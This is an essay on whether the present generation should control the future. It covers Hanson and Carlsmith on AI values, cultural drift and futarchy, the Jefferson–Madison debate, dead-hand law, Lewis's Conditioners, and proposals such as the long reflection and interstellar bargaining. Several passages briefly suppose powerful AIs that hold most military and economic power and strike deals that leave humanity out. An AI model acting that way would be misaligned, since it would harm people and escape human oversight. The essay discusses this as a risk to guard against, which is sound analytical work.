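Many people want to control the future mainly because they fear AI systems with alien values. Hanson suggests in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that they treat AIs as hostile "others", partly because the idea of a metal mind repels them and partly because they fear change. They know little about future AIs, which makes it easier for their fears to grow. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he urges people to let their artificial descendants adapt and choose what they become.

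As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Hanson's argument makes two claims. The first is that AIs will resemble us more than pessimists expect, because people will design them to fill roles in a human economy, and laws and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. The second is that our human descendants will resemble us less than we expect. Values have changed enormously throughout history, mostly because of competition, chance and new technology rather than careful thought, and Hanson expects this to continue even without AI. He sees no good reason to insist on controlling an AI's values if we don't insist on controlling our great-grandchildren's.

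Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs needs more argument. A system can do a human job without having human values, and laws may stop protecting people if AIs hold most of the military and economic power. He points out that tolerance has never required us to trust everyone who is different. If you don't like murder and your neighbour Bob does, you can reasonably try to stop Bob from getting power. Hanson would presumably agree about Bob, so he and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how likely AIs are to behave like Bob.

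Carlsmith is more interested in the claim about our descendants, which is partly a question of fact. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz recounts an argument about it between Hanson and a speaker he calls Katja. She suggests that people change their minds about means while core values such as happiness stay roughly the same, and that human biology limits how far those values can move. Hanson answers that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. His example is doubtful, because Aristotle made *eudaimonia*, usually translated as happiness, the aim of his ethics, though the word means living well more than feeling good. But the biological limit Katja describes would disappear if people learned to redesign their own brains.

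If Hanson is right that, even without AI, our descendants' values would eventually horrify us however long we thought about them, Carlsmith says that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert *more* control, over people as well as machines. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone approves of the process that gave them their own values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we hadn't prevented their existence. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't control us. If they would have come to see that slavery was wrong, the answer may be yes. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with that change, so he can't easily give this answer.

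Hanson shows that having values that differ from ours is not, by itself, a reason to treat AIs differently from later humans. To conclude that we should leave both alone, he must also assume that we are right to leave human values alone. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept his comparison and try to control both. The comparison also doesn't address the fear of being killed by AIs, since people alive today might have to share the world with powerful AIs but will never meet their distant human descendants.

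Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort, and in *An even deeper atheism* he works out what the distrust implies. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to prevent suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but with unlimited power, one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would leave it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endless repetition or a life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If every small difference in values ruins the future, none of us can trust anyone else with it, or even ourselves next year, since a book or a love affair might have changed us by then.

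Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. Carlsmith thinks plenty of people, given total power, would do far better than an AI with an arbitrary goal. People might also agree more after reflection, but he calls that a convenient assumption that still needs evidence. If the differences between people's values would not ruin the future, then the fragility argument does not hold for every difference in values, and some AIs' values may also be close enough to ours.

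He suggests that much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent with total power. People have never shared one set of values, and they live together partly because laws, rivals, and checks and balances keep anyone from gaining that much power. A balance of power between AIs would not be enough by itself. If none of the AIs cared about people, and people had no power of their own, the AIs could make deals that left humanity out.

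One reader of the essay pointed out that population growth also fills the world with people who don't share our values, yet it doesn't seem to make us worse off. This is a fair warning against treating every new mind as an enemy. But newcomers to a country are usually no stronger than the people already there and live under the same laws. The reader also conceded that AIs might be different if they were warlike or united against people.

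### When nobody steers and things get worse

Hanson himself has recently come to see undirected change as a danger, which he calls cultural drift. In The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he argues that cultures stay well adapted if there are many of them, if those with harmful customs shrink or disappear, and if each changes slowly from within. On his account, the world of the 1700s had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and poverty, war and famine eliminated the customs that didn't work. Those cultures have since merged into nations and then into something close to a single world culture. Its wealth protects it from the consequences of its mistakes, and its members celebrate people who change it. He concludes that its changes are now random or harmful.

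His main example is falling birth rates. Replacing each generation takes about 2.1 children per woman. If women everywhere averaged 1.5, each generation would be about 71% as large as the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, a population of eight billion would shrink to fewer than 300 million.

That calculation assumes that everyone follows the trend. If 1% of families had twice as many children as they needed to replace themselves, and their descendants did the same instead of joining the majority, that group would grow about a thousandfold in ten generations, and selection would have returned on its own. Hanson also compares the present with ancient Greece and Rome, where he says fertility fell before civilisation decayed, but two old and poorly recorded cases can't establish a general rule.

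The argument also has a moral gap, because drift can be maladaptive without being bad. Hanson attributes low fertility partly to longer schooling and greater gender equality, which many people regard as moral progress. A culture that abandoned them might outgrow its rivals, but Assadi's distinction applies here too, since a custom can help a population grow while making its members worse off. Hanson says in the same interview that he knows of no objective way to agree on the right values. Drift is bad only if it damages something people care about. Almost everyone would agree that this had happened if a civilisation shrank until it could no longer support schools or hospitals.

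Hanson has worried for years that a world government, which might seem the natural cure for drift, might rot, lead civilisation to suicide, or forbid people to settle space. These dangers seemed remote to him because existing forms of government are too incompetent to run a world for long. But he also invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. He regards it as the most promising remedy for drift, but it may also make these dangers less remote by making government competent enough to run a world for long.

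In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he admits that futarchy could also make drift worse. Governments that worked better would take over more of life from competition, and competition removes harmful customs. Places that gave futarchy adaptive goals would flourish, while places that gave it bad ones would decline faster. He expects this variety to be useful in the long run because the successful places would outcompete the others, though the transition might be painful.

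That reassurance holds only if there is more than one independently governed place. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world futarchy that aims to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while its population shrinks "comfortably toward extinction". Such a government could be stable and popular, and so very different from Caplan's tyranny, but it would share the same defect because no society outside it could show that another way of living worked better.

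Hanson can therefore doubt world government and still want some deliberate steering. He warns on his blog that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation. This brings him closer to Carlsmith, who argued that people who expect drift to end badly have a reason to intervene. But under futarchy voters choose the goals, and on Hanson's account their culture has already drifted.

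## Do the living have a right to bind those who come after them?

Even if a founder who controlled the future gave later people better lives than they would have made for themselves, they could still object that the decisions were theirs to make. If a wise uncle secretly ran his adult niece's finances, she would have a grievance even if he made her rich. *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Lechterman 2023) discusses Jake Zuehl's argument that people in a society likewise need collective control of their own laws, even if a benevolent despot or a supercomputer would govern them more justly. Without it, they would feel like guests in a hotel rather than residents of a home.

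### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris in September 1789, when France was drafting a constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it doesn't. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up.

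Jefferson argued that when a landowner dies, the land goes back to society, and an heir receives it only under society's laws. A landowner therefore has no natural right to burden it with debts that outlast him. If he did, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead. A society has no rights beyond those of its members, so it has no natural right to burden later generations with its debts either.

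To work out how long a decision could bind people, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all came of age on the same day at 21 and died together at 55. They could bind themselves for 34 years at the start, but for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he asked instead when most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. According to a French mortality table, a country with 23,994 births a year would have 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years. He concluded that no public debt could validly last longer than that, and that every constitution and law would expire after the same period. Enforcing one after that would be "an act of force and not of right".

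The number depends on how long people live. If everyone died at exactly 80, half of the adults would be dead after 29 and a half years.

Jefferson expected the reply that the living can always repeal an old law. He answered that this would be enough only if the majority always got its way. In practice people can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery obstruct the majority, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that people have to repeal.

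Jefferson's scheme has trouble meeting its own standard. In his imaginary country, 10,675 people come of age every year, so ten years after a vote, roughly 30% of the adults would have been too young to take part. Agmon points out in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* that the citizens who voted against the law haven't consented either. The electorate of Jefferson's day also left out women and enslaved people, including those he owned.

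### Madison's reply

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison called the idea "a great one" but thought it didn't fit the way human affairs work.

He began with constitutions, arguing that a government people had to renew at fixed dates would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each renewal would encourage new factions. If the people failed to agree in time, the country would have no government.

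On debt, Madison argued that nature gives the living only the unimproved earth. The dead have improved it, and those who benefit from the improvements owe something in return. A loan that pays for repelling an invader helps people many generations later, and may take more than 19 years to repay. Madison's test was that the debts passed on should not exceed the benefits. If a city builds a harbour worth 150 to later residents and leaves them 80 of the debt, they are 70 better off. Jefferson had imagined the French borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry" and leaving their successors to pay interest for ever. That loan fails Madison's test because the successors inherit the debt without any benefit.

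This is a better way to judge debts than a time limit. But it measures only whether later people gain, so it doesn't answer the niece's complaint, since the residents might not have wanted either the harbour or the bill.

Madison's objection to letting ordinary laws expire is harder to answer. Most property rights depend on these laws, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would fight over who should own what afterwards. The obstacles that make laws hard to repeal would also make them hard to renew. Suppose 40% of legislators can block any bill. When laws last until repealed, this minority can reject the repeal of a law that the other 60% oppose. If laws expired, it could end a law that the other 60% support by blocking its renewal. Neither rule ensures that the living majority gets its way, and letting the law against theft expire would probably do more harm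 than keeping a bad tax.

Madison concluded that people who don't object to an established law must count as having tacitly agreed to it. *Secure the Blessing of Liberty to Our Posterity* quotes John Locke's earlier argument that anyone who enjoys possessions under a government tacitly consents to it. Madison added that even majority rule depends on tacit consent. A minority has no natural duty to obey the majority, he argued, so everyone must at some point have agreed to let the majority decide. Unless we assume that people born later agree too, each of them would have to approve every law in person.

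David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in 1748. He compared the citizen to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Silence is good evidence of consent when objecting is easy and likely to work, but not under a government that nobody can change or leave. A founder with very long-term plans would want that kind of government.

Still, Madison hoped lawmakers would use the principle as "a salutary curb" on unjustly burdening their successors, though he doubted they would.

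### Paine and Burke on the dead

The same question divided Thomas Paine and Edmund Burke over the French Revolution. Burke had cited a declaration in which the English Parliament submitted to William and Mary on behalf of the people and their descendants "for ever". Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that Parliament could speak for the people it represented but had no authority over anyone else. He called governing beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He argued that since English law didn't let even parents control their children past the age of 21, Parliament had no right to control people who didn't yet exist.

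Unlike Jefferson in his letter, Paine had no objection to old laws that stayed in force because the living chose not to repeal them. That choice cannot justify a law that permanently forbids its own repeal. Paine also accepted that some public acts should bind later governments. In 1786 he had defended the charter of the Bank of North America, arguing that a new assembly could not cancel a contract on its own.

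In *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, Burke wrote that the state is a partnership among the living, the dead and the unborn, because it exists for science, art and virtue, which take many generations to develop. He contrasted it with a partnership in pepper or coffee, which the partners can dissolve when they like. In November 1789 the French National Assembly took over the property of the Church. Jefferson, in his letter, defended a nation's right to take over land donated "in perpetuity". Burke thought that if long possession gave the Church no protection, nobody's property was safe.

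Burke is right that some projects need help from people not yet born. Nobody would plant a slow-growing forest if the next generation was sure to cut it down. But partners normally negotiate, and the dead can't change their minds and the unborn can't say what they want, so someone alive has to speak for both. Burke's idea of partnership also gives little support to a founder who wants control, because if the unborn are partners, the living have no more right to fix the terms forever than to discard them.

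### How much the law lets the dead decide

Property law has faced this problem for centuries. Alexander (1985) explains in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century* that if a father leaves his son a house on condition that he never sell it, a court can protect the father's freedom or the son's, but not both. Alexander sees no objective way to choose between them.

English judges of the seventeenth century developed the rule against perpetuities as a compromise. On one account that Alexander reports, they sympathised with the old landed families but wouldn't let them lock up their land completely. In its classic form, the rule allows a future gift only if it must either take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. An owner could not leave a farm to the first of his descendants to become a doctor, because that might not happen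 for 300 years. But he could choose a baby as the person whose death starts the 21 years, and if the baby lived to 90, the limit would be 111 years. The rule roughly lets people provide for those they know and for the next generation until it grows up. Some American states have since loosened or abolished it, and Florida now allows trusts to last a thousand years.

Charities have had more freedom, and a charitable trust can last for ever. Lechterman finds this harder to defend than a gift to a relative, because charity affects everyone's surroundings. We tolerate our neighbours' odd causes partly because they have to tolerate ours, but later generations cannot affect earlier ones in return. *Reciprocity, Boundaries, and Regression* makes a similar point about constitutions, warning that rule by earlier generations could become "temporal domination".

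He nevertheless concludes that perpetual charities don't take away a society's control over its own affairs. They supply only part of the money for good causes, so the living can fund other causes, and most have little to do with basic rights. A legislature can also overrule them, for instance by nationalising the health care that an old trust was paying for. He notes that perpetual constitutions are harder to justify on this view, because they dominate a society in a way that one trust among thousands doesn't.

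Lechterman worries mainly about the ignorance of the dead. Thomas Betton, who died in 1723, left half the income of a trust to buy the freedom of British slaves in Turkey and North Africa "forever". That slave market disappeared in the 1830s. But some disputes with dead donors are about principle. In 1961 Marie Robertson gave Princeton University money to train people for government service. The university later used it for a wider range of public careers, and her family objected. She might have had a good reason to want a strong civil service, and her gift could lead later people to consider an argument they would otherwise miss.

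Lechterman therefore proposes letting donors set narrow or permanent terms, subject to regular reviews that could change obsolete ones. Reviewers would need to tell an outdated belief from an unpopular one. This would have been fairly easy with Betton's trust, but much harder with Robertson's gift.

### Clauses that no majority can amend

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' basic role in making laws. Its drafters remembered 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler the power to make laws by himself. The vote reached the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution after the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.

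On a simple reading of Paine, the article is void. But a majority that abolished elections would bind later people far more tightly than the article does. Removing an option can protect the power to choose. A legal ban on selling oneself into slavery, for example, removes one option and preserves many later ones.

*Our Posterity* (2026) argues that we should conserve later people's options and leave them "free to make a world of their own". It reports that 41% of countries now mention future generations in their constitutions. Counting options isn't enough, though, because an option that lets one generation end self-government isn't worth preserving for later people.

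This defence doesn't cover everything in Article 79(3). France is a democracy without federal states, so the ban on abolishing Germany's states limits what Germans can choose without being strictly necessary to protect their power to choose. Germans may be able to remove the ban through Article 146, under which the Basic Law ceases to apply when they freely adopt a new constitution, but lawyers dispute whether the new constitution would have to respect the same principles.

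The same legal device can also protect an injustice. In March 1861 Congress proposed an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish slavery within a state. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its supporters could have said that they too were preventing a temporary majority from doing something terrible. So we have to judge an unamendable clause by whether it keeps all later people able to govern themselves, and not only by how strongly its supporters believed in it.

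### C. S. Lewis and the power to shape descendants

Laws restrict what people can do, but a generation might also decide what its descendants want. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary scholar, argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that this would end the descendants' freedom.

He began with the claim that humanity is gaining power over nature. In practice, he wrote, some people gain power over others and use nature as the instrument. Aircraft let one country bomb another, and contraception lets one generation decide whether the next will exist. Each generation also resists its predecessors by changing what it inherits. But if one generation could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased, he argued, everyone born later would be "weaker, not stronger". They might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they would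 use them.

Only a small group of planners in that generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would hold this power. Lewis thought that if they had rejected traditional morality, they would have only their own impulses to guide them. Those impulses came from such things as heredity and digestion, so nature would then rule humanity through the Conditioners.

This last step is doubtful, because people can reject a tradition and still care about others. The Conditioners might also keep traditional morality and build it into everyone. But his main point doesn't depend on the Conditioners being bad, because even descendants they had made kind would still be subject to their decision.

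A stronger objection is that nobody chooses their first desires. Ours came from genes, parents and chance, and we don't usually conclude that this makes us slaves. Parents try hard to shape what their children will want, and most people think they should.

Lewis answered this question for teaching by comparing traditional teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The teachers must themselves meet the standards they pass on. That is a real difference, but it isn't enough to justify binding the young, since a fanatic may live by every rule he forces on his children.

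Parents' lack of control matters more. The German study of trust and risk-taking found that parents' attitudes only weakly predict their children's. Children also meet teachers and friends who disagree with their parents, and as adults they can leave home. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* that a grown child can look back critically on an upbringing and reject part of it, but cannot do the same with a genetic design. He probably exaggerates the contrast, because some effects of early childhood can't be undone, and a person can act against an inborn tendency. Still, most of us would also object to an upbringing that isolated children and made them incapable of doubt for life.

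So whether influence over people is acceptable depends on whether they can later revise it, and some parents exert the unacceptable kind. The makers of AI systems, or of any other designed successors, could do the same if they learned to permanently fix what those successors wanted.

Control of this kind would also defeat the tests that Jefferson, Madison and Paine relied on. A founder who had made everyone love the constitution could hold a vote on it every 19 years without risking its defeat. Nobody would ask for its repeal either, but the lack of opposition would be evidence only of the founder's success in shaping what people wanted.

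### People who owe their existence to the decision

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty, the non-identity problem. If helping someone across the road can change who is born, as Greaves argued, a major political decision certainly will. Suppose a government fixes a constitution forever, and a woman born two hundred years later resents it. If the government had decided otherwise, she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the decision doesn't seem to have made her worse off, so it is hard to say what she can complain about.

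One reply is that a decision can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. If the people who will exist have poorer lives than those who would have existed instead, that is a reason against the decision. This reply works for pollution or debt, but it depends on the decision's results, so it gives no grounds for objecting to a constitution under which people live well.

A better reply is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who had planned to have no children until a rich man paid them to produce one as his slave. The child would not have existed without the deal and might be glad to be alive, but the slavery would still be wrong. Once born, the child could be freed without ceasing to exist, so the deal would not justify keeping the child enslaved.

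The woman can say the same about the constitution. She may owe her existence to the people who wrote it, but officials of her own time enforce it, and repealing it wouldn't undo her birth. The non-identity problem may undercut some complaints against the dead for having made a rule, but it gives the living no reason to keep obeying it.

This reply is weaker against Lewis's Conditioners. If they had chosen a man's genes so that he would revere them, there would be no earlier version of him to set free, and without their design somebody else would have been born. Some philosophers answer that everyone is owed a certain minimum, whoever they turn out to be. If that minimum includes the ability to question what one has inherited, the Conditioners would have wronged this man even if he were content. But people have to decide what belongs in the minimum, and the Conditioners could have made sure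 that he and all his contemporaries left that ability out.

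## What could one aim at instead of control?

Someone who objects to C. S. Lewis's Conditioners can still want to benefit later generations. They could try to leave people time to think, help them live with their disagreements, or give them better ways of making decisions. They could also focus on the next few decades instead of the distant future. All of these take less foresight than choosing how history should end, though the first three still require somebody to secure the right conditions.

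### Waiting before anything irreversible

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a period they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three phases in humanity's future. People first make the risk of extinction or permanent collapse low and keep it low. During the long reflection, they spend a long time working out what they want, and avoid bold steps they might be unable to reverse, such as redesigning human biology. They try to fulfil humanity's potential only after that.

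Ord suggests that the second phase might take centuries or more. In an interview reprinted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what matters for 10,000 years. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation could last another 500 million years on Earth, 10,000 years would be 0.002% of that time, equivalent to about 14 hours of an eighty-year life. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it. He thinks AI systems could supply arguments, but people should make the judgements, at least at first.

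The plan assumes that careful people will be in charge when decisions are made. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, sees this as a weakness because thoughtful people who are willing to change their minds would probably avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway if they controlled the future. He expects the worst futures to come from events that get out of hand before such people have any say. If they never gain power, having the option to prevent a disaster is worth little.

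### What would it take to enforce the wait?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For instance, nobody decided that twentieth-century cities should depend on cars, but ending that dependence now would mean rebuilding the cities. Preventing all changes of this kind for centuries would require restraining nearly everyone, whereas preventing nuclear war requires restraining only a few governments. Hanson thinks only a world government could restrain so many people. Ord hoped to avoid a world government and wanted only the few binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everybody. Rules that limited might keep people safe but fail to prevent irreversible changes during the long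 reflection.

Hanson also fears that the wait would never end. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. Suppose ending the wait required the consent of twenty blocs of countries, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all twenty would agree is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and a bloc that refused once would probably refuse again.

The wait might also end too soon. Stocker points out in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the agreement would be selfishly rational. Anyone who expected this would have less reason to keep the agreement. If the risk that somebody breaks it is 0.1% a year, the wait has a 74% chance of lasting 300 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Ord's centuries are therefore much more realistic than MacAskill's ten millennia.

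Stocker also objects to the order of events. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, but whether to create one is the kind of decision people were supposed to postpone until they had reflected.

One reader in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* suggested a looser rule that would allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Hanson answered that if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to reverse, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible. That leaves a middle course of agreeing to postpone a few particular acts. Hanson grants that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible.

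MacAskill's more recent proposals are closer to this. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests delaying large claims on resources in space, perhaps under a rule that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The Sun gives off at least a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured a lot of it could outgrow everyone else without fighting. The delay would leave the rest of society free to change, but it would need the agreement of every power able to reach those resources, and the competition that makes the rule desirable would also tempt them to break it.

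### Trading with people who want something else

People might reflect for thousands of years and still disagree. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that today's agreement about the value of health and wealth is a poor guide to whether people would agree after long reflection, because both are useful for almost any purpose. They compare people who have barely begun to reflect to walkers who set out from one spot in different directions. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in bargaining than in eventual agreement.

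Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops dropping litter, each gives up a small convenience for something that matters more to them. Both think the world has improved, though neither has changed the other's mind.

The gains could be much larger in space. Imagine two equally powerful groups that can reach 1,000 galaxies. One cares only about building a good society in the Milky Way. The other wants as much happiness as possible and values every galaxy equally. If they split each galaxy in half, each group gets 50% of what it wants. If the second group swaps its half of the Milky Way for the first group's half of all the others, the first gets 100% and the second gets 99.9%.

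This kind of bargain is impossible if both groups want every galaxy for incompatible purposes, but they can sometimes find a use that suits them both. If one values happiness and the other wisdom, a society of happy, wise people might give each of them 90% of what it wants everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would work for groups with very specific ideas about how best to use resources. Groups with similar values may even have less to offer each other than groups with different values. Two people who care most about worship, but of different gods, would gain less by trading with each other than either would by trading with an environmentalist.

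Great wealth could make this problem worse. Once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, they may turn to wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. By the essay's figures, the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that.

Trade also needs contracts that people can trust, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to provide. Power must be spread widely enough for people with good values to have something to bargain with. Animals and digital minds would have nothing to trade, so they would depend on someone with resources who cares about them. Even a small minority who cared might be able to buy them much better treatment if it cost the majority little. And the majority must not ban what a minority values most. Forethought's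 *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares such bans to today's drug laws, since someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might consider psychedelics among the best things money can buy.

Threats could undo all of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Even rare threats could be ruinous if causing harm takes few resources. Suppose people use 99% of their resources well and devote 1% to carrying out threats, but each unit devoted to threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, so the future is worse than nothing. People with good values are also less likely to make threats, so they could lose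 most of their resources to those who do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats closely. They aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. This is a large gap, since they think partial agreement followed by trade is the most likely way to reach a very good future. Their optimism is limited in any case. MacAskill used to think that if humanity survives, the future would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he now estimates 5 to 10%.

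### Better ways to decide

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader aim that includes the long reflection as one version. A viatopia is a society on track for a nearly ideal future, even if its members don't yet know what that future is. He compares it to a teenager who has no career in mind but gets a good education. He rejects detailed plans for an ideal society because so many past utopias look dreadful to later generations.

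The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a low risk of catastrophe. He would add institutions that keep many futures possible, help better arguments win, and are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

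*How to Make the Future Better* contains more practical suggestions. To keep power spread out, governments could require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and buy military AI from several suppliers. To protect dissent, developers could build communication tools that even a government with advanced AI would find hard to censor.

Better voting rules could also help. Under the usual system, a candidate can win with 40% of the vote even if everyone else prefers both of her rivals. Approval voting lets people support every candidate they find acceptable, so if the other 60% approved both rivals, both would finish ahead of her. Existing institutions rarely adopt such reforms, because new voting rules change who has power. MacAskill therefore thinks the rules new institutions start with could have lasting effects.

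He also revives Jefferson's idea of laws that expire. Major new laws and institutions could lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. Since AI might bring a great deal of change within 20 years, a law could instead expire after computers had done a certain amount of work. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

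Good rules would expire along with bad ones, as under Jefferson's scheme. If a safeguard has an 80% chance of renewal every 20 years, its chance of surviving ten renewals is about 11%. MacAskill recommends temporary rules mainly for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have. They are much less suitable for a ban on seizing power, because a lapse would help a would-be dictator.

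All these proposals assume that a better process will usually lead to a better result. But many of the things that help a society reach good aims also help it reach bad ones. Wealth, technology and coordination would be as useful to a tyranny as to a democracy. Open debate might favor the good aims, but it isn't neutral. A community that regards its scripture as final won't agree that exposing its children to every argument improves their values. MacAskill says he hasn't examined the individual proposals deeply, and he expects many to be misguided or even harmful. For example, some measures meant to keep one country from dominating could contribute to an arms race.

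### Working on the next few decades

Karl Popper recommended piecemeal engineering, in which people deal with the most urgent problems one at a time instead of pursuing a grand design. Its main advantage is that people can check the results. Suppose half of all new policies do one unit of good a year, the other half do one unit of harm, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. If people can identify the harmful policies after five years and end them, over thirty years a good policy produces 30 units and a bad one −5, for an average of 12.5. If nobody could measure the effects, the average would be zero.

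There is also a moral case for staying close to the present. After the revolutions of 1848, the Russian radical Alexander Herzen objected to using living people as pillars for a floor on which others might one day dance. He wrote, "A goal which is infinitely remote is no goal, only a deception." Stocker quotes this passage against the long reflection. Waiting through such a reflection might be best for everyone who will ever live, but many people alive during it would have to give up benefits they could have had.

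This approach works well if the next few decades won't settle the distant future, or if nobody can predict how they will. Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, guessed that civilisation, if it survived, had less than a 50% chance of reaching a lasting state within a thousand years. He warned that people may overestimate their own generation's importance. But he also doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon, and that position is harder to maintain now.

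MacAskill thinks the decisive events could come soon. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives another personal estimate, a chance of more than one in three that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in AI progress, will start within ten years. If he is right, near-term policies may include rules about AI armies or the ownership of space that nobody will be able to change afterwards. Checking results would then no longer help, because people might discover that a policy was harmful and still be unable to end it. He also argues that very powerful AI would create many huge problems at once, and that dealing with them one by one gives no guidance on which should come first.

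Someone who works only on near-term problems could meet much of this objection by also avoiding support for anything that later people couldn't undo. They would have to judge whether people could reverse a decision, but they wouldn't have to predict life in the year 3000. This brings back part of the case for keeping options open, without requiring a 10,000-year debate.

### Is this control by another name?

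Someone has to enforce the wait, uphold the contracts and keep power divided. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may have to lock in some institutions to stop someone from locking in a whole set of values. Hanson replies in his Overcoming Bias review that any power strong enough to limit competition and protect a long period of debate might become the source of lock-in. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. A compromise could have the same result, because a world government could hold all the power and rule according to a negotiated agreement, as Baumann notes.

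Hanson is right that these aims involve some control, but the amount varies greatly. For example, a rule could forbid anyone from claiming another star system without international agreement, and lapse after 20 years unless countries renewed it. That would restrict one kind of act and leave open what people eventually do with the stars. A charter that assigned every reachable star to a particular use forever would control far more. Whoever wrote it would have to know what is best, and nobody could correct the mistakes. The temporary rule could also be a mistake, but it would do much less harm.

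A narrow rule can still require broad powers. To enforce a ban on secretly developing dangerous AI, for example, inspectors might need access to every large data centre in the world. An expiry date on those powers also means little if the enforcer can ignore it. Several states that watch each other could probably hold one another to the date, but a single power that commanded every army could keep its powers after the date had passed.

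People with different values may find it easier to agree on narrow prohibitions than on what kind of future to aim for. A reader commenting on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* claims that people agree more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve. The reader gives no evidence, but the claim seems plausible, since a Christian and a hedonist can both want to prevent a nuclear war while disagreeing about the ideal society.

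Making no rules would also favour some futures over others. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that, by default, the resources of space will go to whichever country or company seizes them first. The winner would then decide what to do with them without anyone else's agreement.
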